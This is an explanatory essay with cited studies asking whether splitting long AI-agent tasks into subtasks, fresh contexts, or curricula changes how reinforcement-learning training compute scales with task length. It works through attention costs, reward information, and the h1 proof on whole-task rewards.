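# Does splitting long tasks into subtasks change how the compute cost of training AI agents grows with task length?

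## What the question asks

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a shell command or a web search. The program carries it out, and the model reads the result and writes the next action. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. The tasks keep getting longer. A software job can need a hundred actions or more, compared with a single answer for a maths question. Longer tasks take more compute to learn.

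One proposed remedy is to split a long task into short subtasks and have the model work on each separately. This can clearly save some compute, but it is much less clear whether it changes how fast training compute grows with task length. Splitting might only reduce the compute somewhat for every task, or shift it to dividing the task and combining the results.

### How an agent learns from its attempts

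In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues trained an open 72-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in Python code. For each task, the model had a bug report, a sandboxed copy of the code, and tools for searching, editing and running it.

Each round of training used a sample of tasks, and the model made ten complete attempts, or rollouts, at each one. After each rollout, the task's tests ran on the finished code. The rollout scored 1 if they passed and 0 if they failed, minus a penalty if the agent had taken too many steps. A single score like this for the outcome of the entire task is called a whole-task reward.

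The training program then compared the ten rollouts with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the ten pass, and we ignore the length penalty, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets +2 and each failure gets −0.5. The program assigns that number to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model wrote during the rollout. It then adjusts the model to make tokens with positive numbers more likely and tokens with negative numbers less likely. The next round starts from the updated model. This training, together with a warm-up phase in which the model imitated its own successful attempts, raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports, from 11% to 39%.

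If all ten rollouts in a group fail, or all ten succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Golubev and colleagues drop such rollouts from the update, but the compute to generate them has already been used. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retires tasks that the model always solves or repeatedly fails. *SWE-RM* (2025), which uses 16 rollouts per problem, leaves out problems that are too easy or too hard. The method needs groups that contain both successes and failures, and these are hard to get on long tasks.

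### Why long tasks strain the method

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the task. It finishes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks, and fewer than 1% of five-hundred-step tasks. At five hundred steps, about one in sixteen groups of ten rollouts contains a success, and the other fifteen are wasted.

This is a simplification. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, call independent errors only a useful null model. In the studies they cover, failures cluster at particular stages, and runs tend either to go well or to fail completely. But the scarcity is real. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final outcome left about 0.2% of rollouts usable for training, against about 95% with the method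 it proposes.

Even when some runs succeed, the single score gives little information about which actions earned it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this credit assignment problem, gives the example of one wrong tool call at turn 3, which receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Early errors like this seem to be common. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full and trace each failure to its origin. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. These figures depend on the model's judgement, but in most of the runs that also had human labels, the model placed the origin at or before the step that people had marked as decisive.

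Long tasks also require agents to process a lot of text. In a standard agent, the whole history of actions and results feeds into every new action, so later steps take more compute than earlier ones (the next section gives the formula). Zhang estimates that a typical agent run takes 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, compared with perhaps 30,000 tokens for a hard competition maths problem. Developers therefore limit the length of runs. Liu and colleagues stop every rollout at 100 turns or 131,072 tokens. *SWE-RM* uses a window of 128,000 tokens because most problems fit into it and a window of 256,000 would have taken more compute.

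*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing task length alone was enough to make training severely unstable. Long tasks are usually also harder, so the paper isolated the effect of length by using tasks that have the same decision rules and reasoning and differ only in how many actions they require.

### What "splitting the task" can mean

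Suppose an agent has to add user accounts to a small web application. It must create the database tables, write the login code, build the sign-in pages, and set up password-reset emails. Each part takes 50 steps, so the project takes 200. At the end, a test suite checks that a user can sign up, log in, and reset the password. Flat training means training one model on the whole project without explicitly dividing it into parts. In the simplest case, the agent works in one continuous context and gets one score at the end. A developer who wants to split the project can divide at least three different things, and studies often mix them.

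One of them is the context. The agent builds the tables, writes a short note about what it built, then starts the login code in a fresh context window that holds little besides the note. This is called context compaction when the same agent continues. One model instance, the orchestrator, can also hand each part to another instance, a subagent, that works in its own window. Either way, the project still takes 200 steps and the reward still comes only after the final test suite. *HIPIF* (2026) takes roughly this approach, folding away the history of finished subgoals but training the agent end to end.

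Such a split reduces how much text the model has to process. It does not directly make success more common, though a shorter context may make each step more reliable. However, *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a subagent cannot see the main context, so it has to be given the information it needs, and the same information often ends up in several context windows.

A developer can instead keep the context window the same and divide the reward into subtask rewards. The agent goes through all 200 steps in one context, but it earns a point when the tables pass their own tests, another for the login code, and so on. A rollout that builds good tables but fails at the login code then still provides a useful training signal, whereas a whole-task reward would be zero. *HiPER* (2026) divides the learning signal differently, with separate credit for choosing subgoals and for the low-level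 actions that carry them out. Subtask rewards don't shorten the contexts, and they require intermediate tests that measure the right thing. For example, tables can pass their own tests and still lack a column that password resets will need.

The most thorough split divides the training itself. The developer trains one model on 50-step database jobs and another on login code, then combines them. No rollout exceeds 50 steps, which eases all the strains: contexts are short, successes are less rare, and each score covers fewer actions. But neither model has trained on the whole project, so any problems in combining their work arise after training. Plan-and-Act, a system that Chen and colleagues discuss, trains a planner separately from the executor that follows its plans. *HiMAC* (2026) only partly divides the training, since it separates planner from executor but improves them together over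 repeated rounds.

A curriculum over length resembles splitting tasks into subtasks, but it is a different method. A single model trains on short tasks first and on longer ones as it improves, as in *h1* (2025). This divides training into stages, but the model eventually practises the long task.

Real systems tend to combine these. A subagent usually gets a fresh context, and sometimes its own score and separate training. Kim and colleagues use "horizon reduction" to mean both letting the agent bundle several steps into one action and giving it subgoals. If a combined system beats flat training, the result does not show which component caused the improvement. This matters here because a fresh context reduces the compute used per attempt, while subtask rewards reduce the number of attempts the model needs, which the theoretical literature calls sample complexity.

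### The possible answers

The compute cost here is all the compute needed to bring an agent to a fixed success rate on tasks of a given length. Splitting tasks could make this compute grow more slowly with task length, or reduce it by the same proportion at every length. It could also shift compute elsewhere, most likely to integration, meaning dividing the work, passing results between parts, joining them, and repairing what breaks when they are combined. For example, in *OneDayAgent* (2026), a program for running long everyday tasks, a separate synthesizer has to combine the subtasks' answers and files into one product after all the subtasks finish.

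The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units. They are based on the assumptions that flat training takes four times as much compute whenever the task length doubles, and that splitting produces 50-step subtasks.

| Task length in steps | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat training | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Slower growth, total cost | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Constant-factor saving, total cost | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
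| Moved cost, training the parts | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Moved cost, integration | 0 | 8 | 48 | 224 |
| Moved cost, total | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

On the 200-step project, flat training takes 64 units of compute, and the measured training compute of the split system is 16 in every scenario. That fourfold saving therefore can't show which scenario is true. Adding the 400-step column distinguishes a constant-factor saving from slower growth, because each doubling of task length quadruples compute under the first and only doubles it under the second. By 3,200 steps, the constant-factor method would take sixteen times as much compute as the slower-growing one (4,096 against 256). At 50 steps, though, the constant-factor method takes less, so a study of short tasks alone would pick the wrong method for long ones.

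Measuring more task lengths does not reveal compute that has moved from training the parts to integrating them. The row for training the parts matches the slower-growth row at every length, and only the integration row shows the difference. A study therefore needs to measure several lengths and count all the compute used. The table shows the extreme case, in which integration uses all the compute saved on the parts. If integration compute only doubled with each doubling of length, total compute would still grow more slowly than in flat training, but from a higher starting point.

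Training reports rarely provide this kind of evidence, because the training they describe is meant to produce a good agent. Golubev and colleagues trained at two context lengths, 65,000 and then 131,000 tokens, but they also changed the batch size, task difficulty and other settings between the two stages, so we can't calculate a growth rate from their results.

An agent's performance at one task length also doesn't reliably predict its performance at another. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model that learned four-step workflows from worked examples completed every four-step test task, a quarter of the eight-step tasks, and none of the sixteen-step ones. But Kim and colleagues found that agents trained by reinforcement learning with shortened horizons could often handle longer versions of the same tasks without further training. The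 two studies used different training methods and tasks, and I would not expect either result to hold everywhere.

### Task length and time horizon

Task length here means the number of steps or tokens that an agent needs to finish a task, which can be smaller than the number in its log. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations, so a long log may come from a short task that the agent struggled with.

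The best-known figures about long tasks are the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They measure the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff estimate how long a skilled human takes to do each of a set of mostly software tasks, usually by paying people to do them. They then run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions.

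So when the time horizon doubles, task length need not double. Difficulty for AI also does not rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

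METR also counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because anyone could hand them to 1,000 workers. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. In the web application, writing help pages for fifty features would be easy to split, but finding out why one login in a hundred fails would not. Success at splitting the help pages is therefore poor evidence that splitting would work for the login bug.

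The answer matters for forecasts because a steep rise in training cost with task length would slow progress. The essay *METR Time Horizons* expects progress on time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute spending. If splitting tasks makes cost grow more slowly with length, progress would slow less, and the same budget could train agents on much longer tasks.

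## How compute cost grows with task length

For a task that is T tokens long, the total compute needed to train an agent is:

C(T) = N(T) × c(T) + I(T)

N(T) is the number of rollouts the model needs to reach a fixed success rate, c(T) is the compute per rollout, including the model update that follows, and I(T) is the integration compute, which is zero in flat training.

Training compute is the number of rollouts, N(T), multiplied by the compute per rollout, c(T). If a task twice as long needs twice as many rollouts, and each rollout takes twice the compute, training takes four times the compute. Slowing the growth of c(T) does not by itself slow the growth of N(T).

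### The compute for one rollout

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying tokens by the model's weights. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, reading or writing one token takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter, and learning from that token in the update takes about 6. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so only those weights count. This part of the compute does not depend on the token's position, so it is the same for the 500,000th token as for the fifth.

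Attention is different. It is the mechanism by which the model compares each token with all the earlier tokens in the context and draws information from the relevant ones. The fifth token has four predecessors, and the 500,000th has almost half a million. If we also count each token's comparison with itself, a context of T tokens needs this many comparisons:

1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2 ≈ T²/2

Doubling the length therefore quadruples the attention compute. Now suppose the agent does the same work in segments of S tokens, each in a fresh context. There are T/S segments with about S²/2 comparisons each:

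(T/S) × S²/2 = T × S/2

If S stays fixed, doubling the task length only doubles the comparisons. Growth changes from quadratic to linear.

However, the segments have to stay the same size when the task gets longer. If a developer always splits a project among four subagents, each one gets T/4 tokens, and the total number of comparisons is T²/8. That is a quarter of the original number at every length, so the saving is a constant factor.

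The notes that the agent passes between segments must also stay the same size, however long the task is. If each segment opened with a summary 1% as long as the history so far, the total amount of summary text the agent reads would grow with the square of the task length. Training methods such as Reasoning Cache, in which a model continues from its own summaries, rely on a short summary containing enough information.

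Tools and environments also take time, and GPUs may sit idle while they run. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) profiled the training of an 8-billion-parameter model on software bugs. A normal round of rollouts and updating took 366 seconds. Generating text took 54% of that time, updating the model 23%, and starting the sandboxes 15%. Rounds in which sandboxes failed averaged 513 seconds. Such failures happened about once in ten rounds in the team's production system.

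An agent can continue in the same sandbox when it starts a fresh context, but training on each subtask separately requires a new sandbox. In the web application from the previous section, every attempt at the login code would need a sandbox that already contains working database tables.

### An example with 512,000 tokens

Qwen2.5-32B is an open model with about 32 billion parameters. It has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, so each layer represents each token as 5,120 numbers. *InftyThink* (2025) proposes reasoning in short segments with summaries between them. Its formulas give a fixed 69.3 billion FLOPs for each token the model reads or writes, plus 1.31 million × t FLOPs for attention at position t. The training update takes about three times as much of both the fixed and attention compute, so the ratios below hold for it too.

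A 512,000-token rollout in one context takes 207.3 quadrillion FLOPs, of which attention accounts for 171.8 quadrillion. The remaining 35.5 quadrillion are for operations that take the same number of FLOPs per token at any context length. Splitting the rollout into 32 segments of 16,000 tokens reduces attention by a factor of 32, to 5.4 quadrillion FLOPs. The other operations still take 35.5 quadrillion, so the total falls to 40.9 quadrillion.

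The agent also needs a way to carry information between segments. Suppose it ends each segment except the last by writing a 1,000-token summary, which it reads at the start of the next. Writing and reading the 31 summaries adds 62,000 tokens, about 12% more text. This brings the total to 46.5 quadrillion FLOPs and reduces the saving from a factor of 5.1 to 4.5.

The next table repeats the calculation for other task lengths, in quadrillions of FLOPs.

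| Task length in tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 | 2,048,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One context | 2.9 | 19.6 | 207 | 2,891 |
| Segments with summaries | 2.7 | 11.5 | 46.5 | 187 |
| Saving factor | 1.06 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 15.5 |

Task length quadruples from each column to the next. Between the last two columns, compute per rollout rises 14-fold with one context and fourfold with segments. Fresh contexts therefore slow the growth in compute per rollout, but the difference is barely visible on short tasks.

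Training measurements are consistent with this. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) trained a model to reason in fixed-size chunks and timed one round of reinforcement learning at different reasoning lengths. The time grew quadratically with length when the model reasoned in a single context, and linearly when it reasoned in chunks. The paper also calculates that chunking takes 17 times fewer FLOPs at one million tokens, but can be slower below 32,000 tokens.

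### Where the saving begins

In Qwen2.5-32B, attention uses as much compute as the rest of the model for the token at position 52,900. Summed over a whole rollout, the two are equal at about 106,000 tokens. In shorter rollouts, the rest of the model uses more compute than attention. Splitting the context can't reduce that compute, because it is the same per token at any context length.

The crossover depends mainly on the model's width. How To Scale Your Model derives a rule of thumb for training, in which D is the width:

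attention FLOPs ÷ other FLOPs = T ÷ 8D

At a width of about 8,000, the two costs are equal at roughly 64,000 tokens. This rule counts each token's comparisons with later tokens, which a language model ignores. Software that skips those comparisons doubles the crossover to roughly 128,000 tokens. Smaller models reach the crossover at shorter lengths. Under the InftyThink formulas, it is about 77,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) also finds that the balance depends on model size and context length, and that attention takes the vast majority of FLOPs at 128,000 tokens.

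Zhang puts typical agent runs at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, a range that starts near the crossover and extends well beyond it. Liu and colleagues stop their rollouts at about 131,000 tokens. At that length, using the segments in the example would reduce Qwen2.5-32B's compute by around 40%.

This calculation assumes that the agent program caches the model's intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Without a cache, the model would reprocess the whole history at every turn. In a run of 100 turns with 5,120 tokens each, it would process 25.9 million tokens instead of 512,000. Fresh contexts would then save a lot of compute even on fairly short tasks, because they would also reduce the part of the compute that doesn't depend on context length.

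Caches are common in practice. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the model read, rather than wrote, 77% to 86% of the tokens in its agent workloads, and that caching raised rollout throughput by up to 3.4 times when GPUs were scarce. A study that compares fresh contexts with an uncached baseline would therefore overstate how much compute the fresh contexts save.

Newer models also reduce the compute used by attention, either by making fewer comparisons between tokens or by doing less work for each one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that compresses groups of earlier tokens into single entries. Some layers attend only to the most relevant entries, while others compress the tokens much more heavily and attend to every entry. At one million tokens, the larger version needs 27% of the FLOPs per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs. The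 number of entries still grows with the context, so these changes mostly move the crossover to longer tasks.

Kimi K3, another open model, goes further by having most of its layers keep a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every earlier token, so their cost per token stops growing (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). But *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists 24 full-attention layers alongside 69 of these cheaper ones, and the cost of the full-attention layers is still quadratic.

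If Qwen2.5-32B had the same mix of layers, and we ignore the small amount of compute the fixed-size memory uses, the crossover would move from 106,000 tokens to about 410,000. Splitting the 512,000-token rollout would then reduce compute by a factor of 1.9 instead of 4.5. If every layer had a fixed-size memory, compute per rollout would already grow linearly with length, so fresh contexts would not improve the growth rate.

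FLOP counts leave out memory access. While a model writes, its GPU spends much of the time fetching cached results from memory, and the cache grows with the context. In *Libra*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed a 32-billion-parameter model as its outputs grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Rollout time rose 95-fold, from 30 seconds to 2,850, while update time rose only 3.9-fold. For the same increase in length, the formulas for the similar Qwen2.5-32B predict about 41 times as many FLOPs.

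Fresh contexts can therefore save GPU time on tasks too short for them to save many FLOPs. *The Markovian Thinker* reports that reasoning in chunks, each with a fresh context, cut the time for a round of training to 215 seconds, from 248.5 for a baseline that reasoned in one context of up to 24,000 tokens. Generation time fell from 170 seconds to 130, while the update time rose from 70 to 80. Because developers pay for GPU hours, chunking probably starts saving them money on shorter tasks than the FLOP count suggests.

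### How much each rollout teaches

The other factor, N(T), depends on how much the model learns from each rollout. With a whole-task reward, N(T) can rise steeply because the success rate may fall exponentially with task length. Some training programs keep generating rollouts until they have enough groups that contain both successes and failures. *ROSE*, by Gao and colleagues, profiles one run in which this required up to 5.7 times the intended batch size.

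In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how many bits of information such rewards contain. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. In pre-training, where a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, each token provides at most 16 bits early on and about 3 for most of the process. A pass/fail reward provides at most one bit for the entire rollout.

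METR let o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025, use about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. Ord guesses that o3 needed to write about one million tokens on tasks at the edge of its ability. If so, training on such tasks would yield less than one bit of information per million tokens written, roughly a millionth of what pre-training provides for the same compute.

One bit is also the best case. If a fraction p of rollouts succeeds, the information per rollout is:

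H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10%, and 0.08 at 1%.

Ord warns that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit could raise them, and that some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds on the last point. Reinforcement learning often produces large gains within tens of updates, which would be very surprising if only the number of bits mattered. The essay argues that this happens because a reward is entirely about succeeding at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with the task. Bits are still scarce, according to the essay, and reinforcement learning works only when the model is already fairly close to being able to do the task.

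I find this persuasive as an objection to the comparison with pre-training, but it does not affect the part of Ord's estimate that matters most here: the information per token from a single pass/fail reward falls at least in proportion to task length.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly in practice, based on charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. Letting a model use 100 times as much compute to answer raised its score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

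The AI research organisation Epoch AI replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from letting models make good use of longer outputs. But it considers the 10,000 figure weak, because Ord read the slopes from a few data points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers. The slope also depends on the training algorithm. In one study, at much smaller scale, a better algorithm had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Epoch adds that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. These points weaken Ord's claim about scaling, but they don't address his estimate of bits per token.

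The two arguments are also less closely connected than they look. In the comments on *How well does RL scale*, an online copy of Ord's essay, a reader named Jacob pointed out that a constant shortage of information would multiply the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Returns would therefore not diminish faster, as they would if rollouts got longer during training.

Ord largely agreed, and gave the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose outputs lengthened from about 500 tokens to 9,000 during training. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, 100 times the compute produces only 10 times as many rollouts. Jacob suggested controlling rollout length as a remedy. Splitting a task into separately trained parts is one way to do that.

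### What subtask rewards would change

Suppose each of the 32 segments in the 512,000-token example is a subtask with its own pass/fail test. The upper limit on information then rises from 1 bit per rollout to 32, or from one bit per 512,000 tokens to one per 16,000. If longer tasks contain more subtasks of the same size, the limit per token no longer falls as tasks get longer. That would change the growth rate, although pre-training would still provide about 48,000 times as much information per token.

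However, the full 32 bits are available only if each subtask succeeds half the time, independently of the others. The whole task would then succeed about once in four billion attempts. Subtask rewards help most in this case, because the model would learn practically nothing from a whole-task reward.

The advantage shrinks as the agent improves. When the agent completes the whole task half the time, it completes each subtask about 98% of the time. All 32 results together provide at most 4.8 bits, compared with 1 bit from the whole-task reward. With 320 subtasks and the same success rate on the whole task, the limit is 7.1 bits. The task is ten times as long but provides only about 1.5 times as much information, so information per token falls almost as fast as with a single reward. In this simple model, subtask rewards change how fast compute cost grows with task length while the agent is learning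 to do the subtasks, but much less while it is learning to do the whole task reliably.

Subtask rewards also don't reflect problems that the subtask tests fail to catch, such as the missing database column in the web application. If only a test of the finished application can reveal the problem, each test result still takes a full-length rollout.

Some ways of using these rewards also make updates take more compute. A training program may turn every step into a separate example that includes all the earlier steps. A 100-step run then produces 100 examples containing 5,050 steps' worth of text in total, and this total grows with the square of the number of steps.

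*psRL* (Yu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, updates took more than five times as long, while rollout time barely changed. For an industrial network-operations agent, methods of this kind made total training time 1.78 to 2.5 times as long, but the final reward was also nearly 1.8 times as high. Agents that replaced the earlier history with summaries avoided the large increase. The team's software, which processes shared text only once, raised training throughput by up to 5.2 times over existing systems.

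### A ledger of costs

The compute needed to combine subtask results can also grow faster than task length. Suppose an orchestrator reads a 1,000-token report on each 16,000-token subtask, all in one context. Its context is a sixteenth of the task length, so its attention compute is 256 times smaller than in flat training, but it still grows quadratically with task length. Checking every pair of subtasks for conflicts would take 496 checks for 32 subtasks and 2,016 for 64. If the task allows it, a developer can avoid this growth by summarising reports in layers or checking only the parts that interact.

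| Cost | What splitting can lower | What splitting can add |
|---|---|---|
| Length-independent compute | Little when the agent uses a cache; much more without one | Writing and reading summaries, and repeating instructions |
| Attention | Quadratic growth becomes linear if segments and summaries stay the same size | A little attention to the summaries |
| Tools and environment | Nothing directly | More sandbox start-ups if subtasks train separately |
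| Updates | Attention, if training examples are short | Repeated history, if every step becomes a separate example |
| Number of rollouts | Many failed attempts, if subtask rewards are available and measure the right thing | Full-length rollouts to correct what subtask tests miss |
| Integration | Nothing, since flat training has none | Dividing the work, passing and joining results, and repairing conflicts |

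## A proof about whole-task rewards, and a test of it

The number of rollouts, N(T), can grow much faster than the compute for each one. If one wrong step ruins the task, as in the earlier example, an agent with 80% accuracy per step completes a 20-step task about once in 87 attempts and a 50-step task about once in 70,000. Each extra step multiplies the attempts per success by 1.25, so the number doubles about every three steps. This exponential growth eventually exceeds the quadratic growth in attention compute.

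The same arithmetic also has an encouraging side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the length of task that a model completes half the time, where p is its accuracy per step:

length = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

This gives 3 steps at 80% accuracy, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks feasible, but it is hard to train for that gain when the agent almost never receives a reward.

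*h1*, by researchers at Oxford, Princeton and Microsoft, pairs a proof about this problem with an experiment. In the proof, training directly on full-length tasks needs a batch of rollouts that grows exponentially with task length. The required batch grows only linearly if training uses either a curriculum of progressively longer tasks or a reward for every step.

### How the proof works

The proof treats a task as a chain of H steps. The accuracy at step j, given that all earlier steps were right, is:

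q(j) = p × σ(j)

Here p is the atomic reliability, the model's accuracy on a single step by itself. The other factor, σ(j), is a reliability specific to that depth, and covers skills such as keeping track of earlier results. It equals 1 at the first step. The chance of completing the whole task is the product of all the accuracies:

s(H) = q(1) × q(2) × … × q(H)

When s(H) is small, the few successful rollouts carry nearly all the information. The proof measures this with a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average update with its random variation between batches. For a batch of N rollouts, the ratio is proportional to N × s(H), so keeping the ratio constant requires N to grow in proportion to 1/s(H). At 80% accuracy per step, going from 20 steps to 50 requires a batch about 800 times as large.

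Each update also achieves less. Even without noise, the improvement the proof guarantees is proportional to the square of the success rate, so it shrinks by a factor of about 650,000 over the same range. These figures describe the start of training, since updates get larger and less noisy once successes become more common.

Under the curriculum, the model practises one-step tasks until it is reliable, then two-step tasks, and so on. To complete 50-step tasks half the time, it must get the newest step right 98.6% of the time at each stage before moving on. By that point the newest step fails only about once in 72 attempts. The model learns nothing from a batch with no failures, so the batch has to contain on the order of 72 rollouts. For a 100-step task, the required accuracy is 99.3% and the newest step fails about once in 144 attempts, so doubling the task length doubles the batch size.

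The batch size grows linearly, but total compute grows faster. If every stage took the same number of updates, a task of H steps would need H stages, each with batches proportional to H, and rollouts would average H/2 steps across the stages. The total number of steps would then grow with the cube of task length, or eightfold per doubling, not counting any additional compute from quadratic attention. This is still much slower than exponential growth.

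### What the proof assumes

The result depends on several simplifications:

- One wrong step fails the task for good. The agent cannot notice an error and repair it.
- At the start of training, accuracy at every depth stays a fixed distance below 100%, however long the task is.
- Each depth has its own parameters. Training on shorter tasks improves the shared atomic reliability but cannot improve σ at greater depths.
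- The model does not forget earlier steps while it learns later ones.
- Learning does not slow down too sharply as accuracy approaches the target.
- Every long task begins with a shorter one, so a developer can always make an easier version by cutting off the end.

The proof assumes that agents can't repair mistakes, which is a poor fit for coding agents because they run tests and fix what fails. Their success rates may fall much more slowly with task length than the proof assumes. The proof also depends heavily on its last assumption. A chain of maths problems is easy to cut short, but it's not obvious what the first tenth of a debugging job would be, or how to score it.

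Separate parameters for each depth are an extreme assumption too, since real models use the same weights throughout. Without that assumption, practice on short tasks could directly help with longer ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar contrast for a very simple transformer that shares its parameters across steps. The model sees two chains of linked points and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain containing the starting point. If enough of the training examples start near the end of a chain, the model learns in polynomial time to follow the links. If every example starts far from the end, it has learned practically nothing even after exponentially long training. So the exponential barrier does not depend on giving each depth its own parameters.

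The result in *h1* does depend on scoring the task as all or nothing. Its reward comes only at the end, and only if every step was right. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) studies end-of-task rewards that instead add up over the steps. It finds that learning from the total alone is not inherently harder than learning from each step's reward, provided that the data covers the relevant behaviour well enough. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that seeing only the total makes learning from recorded attempts harder by one extra factor of task length. But when the score requires every step to succeed, the same paper gives a lower bound that doubles with every added step.

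A developer could therefore avoid the worst growth without dividing the task, by giving partial credit at the end. In the web application from earlier, the final test suite could award a quarter of a point for each working feature.

### A curriculum gains as much as rewards for each step

*h1* also analyses dense rewards, which give a point at every step as long as all the steps so far are correct. Early in training, the model earns points only on the first few steps, so it learns those steps. As they become reliable, it reaches later steps often enough to learn them too. This produces the same progression as a curriculum without changing the tasks. The required batch again grows linearly with task length, and the improvement per update is the same.

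So a curriculum also avoids exponential growth in compute, with a whole-task reward, a single context and one model. If a study shows that splitting tasks beats training directly on long ones, the advantage may come only from the easier practice that splitting provides. Comparing splitting with a curriculum would be fairer.

In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) state the general condition that a curriculum saves attempts if its stages together need fewer attempts than direct training. For example, if each of ten stages multiplies the difficulty by ten, direct training takes on the order of ten billion attempts, while the curriculum takes about ten per stage, or a hundred in total. But if one stage contains most of the difficulty, the curriculum saves little. The paper proves exponential savings for curricula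 that gradually lengthen the task and for curricula of hints, in which the model first completes a nearly finished solution and then starts from less and less of it.

Splitting a task into subtasks might still have a smaller advantage of its own. In a curriculum, the model has to work through the first 49 steps every time it practises the fiftieth. If a developer could start it from a correct state after step 49, each attempt would take one step. By the rough count above, total practice would then grow with the square of task length instead of the cube. This calculation goes beyond what *h1* proves, and it leaves out the work of preparing correct starting states and training the model on the whole task.

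Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how much a curriculum changes the growth rate. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles whose proofs had a chosen number of levels, and counted the updates needed to reach 90% accuracy. In puzzles that used "if-then" and "and", the count followed a power law for each way of choosing the training examples:

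| Training examples | Exponent | Increase in updates when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum of increasing depth | 1.33 | 2.5-fold |
| Even mix of all depths | 1.70 | 3.2-fold |
| Deepest puzzles only | 2.36 | 5.1-fold |

This is a change in growth rate without subtasks or fresh contexts. Counting updates understates how fast compute grows, because deeper puzzles also have longer prompts and answers. When Wang and colleagues counted FLOPs, the exponent for the even mix was about 2.3.

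Even training on the deepest puzzles alone did not produce exponential growth. One likely reason is that each puzzle had four possible answers, so a guess still earned a reward a quarter of the time. But in the task that Ran-Milo and colleagues analyse, a guess is right half the time and training only on hard examples is still exponentially slow, because the reward gives almost no information about which steps were right. The starting model probably matters too, since Wang and colleagues used a pretrained language model that could already solve shallow puzzles. Their power law also covers only a limited range of depths, so it does not rule out steeper growth beyond that range.

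### The test on chained maths problems

To test the theory, the *h1* team built long tasks from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The answer to each problem determines a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter's pay of $10 determines the price of a wallet, $100, and the $5 the buyer still needs determines the number of pages in a letter. The model receives the whole chain in one prompt and earns a reward only if its final answer is correct.

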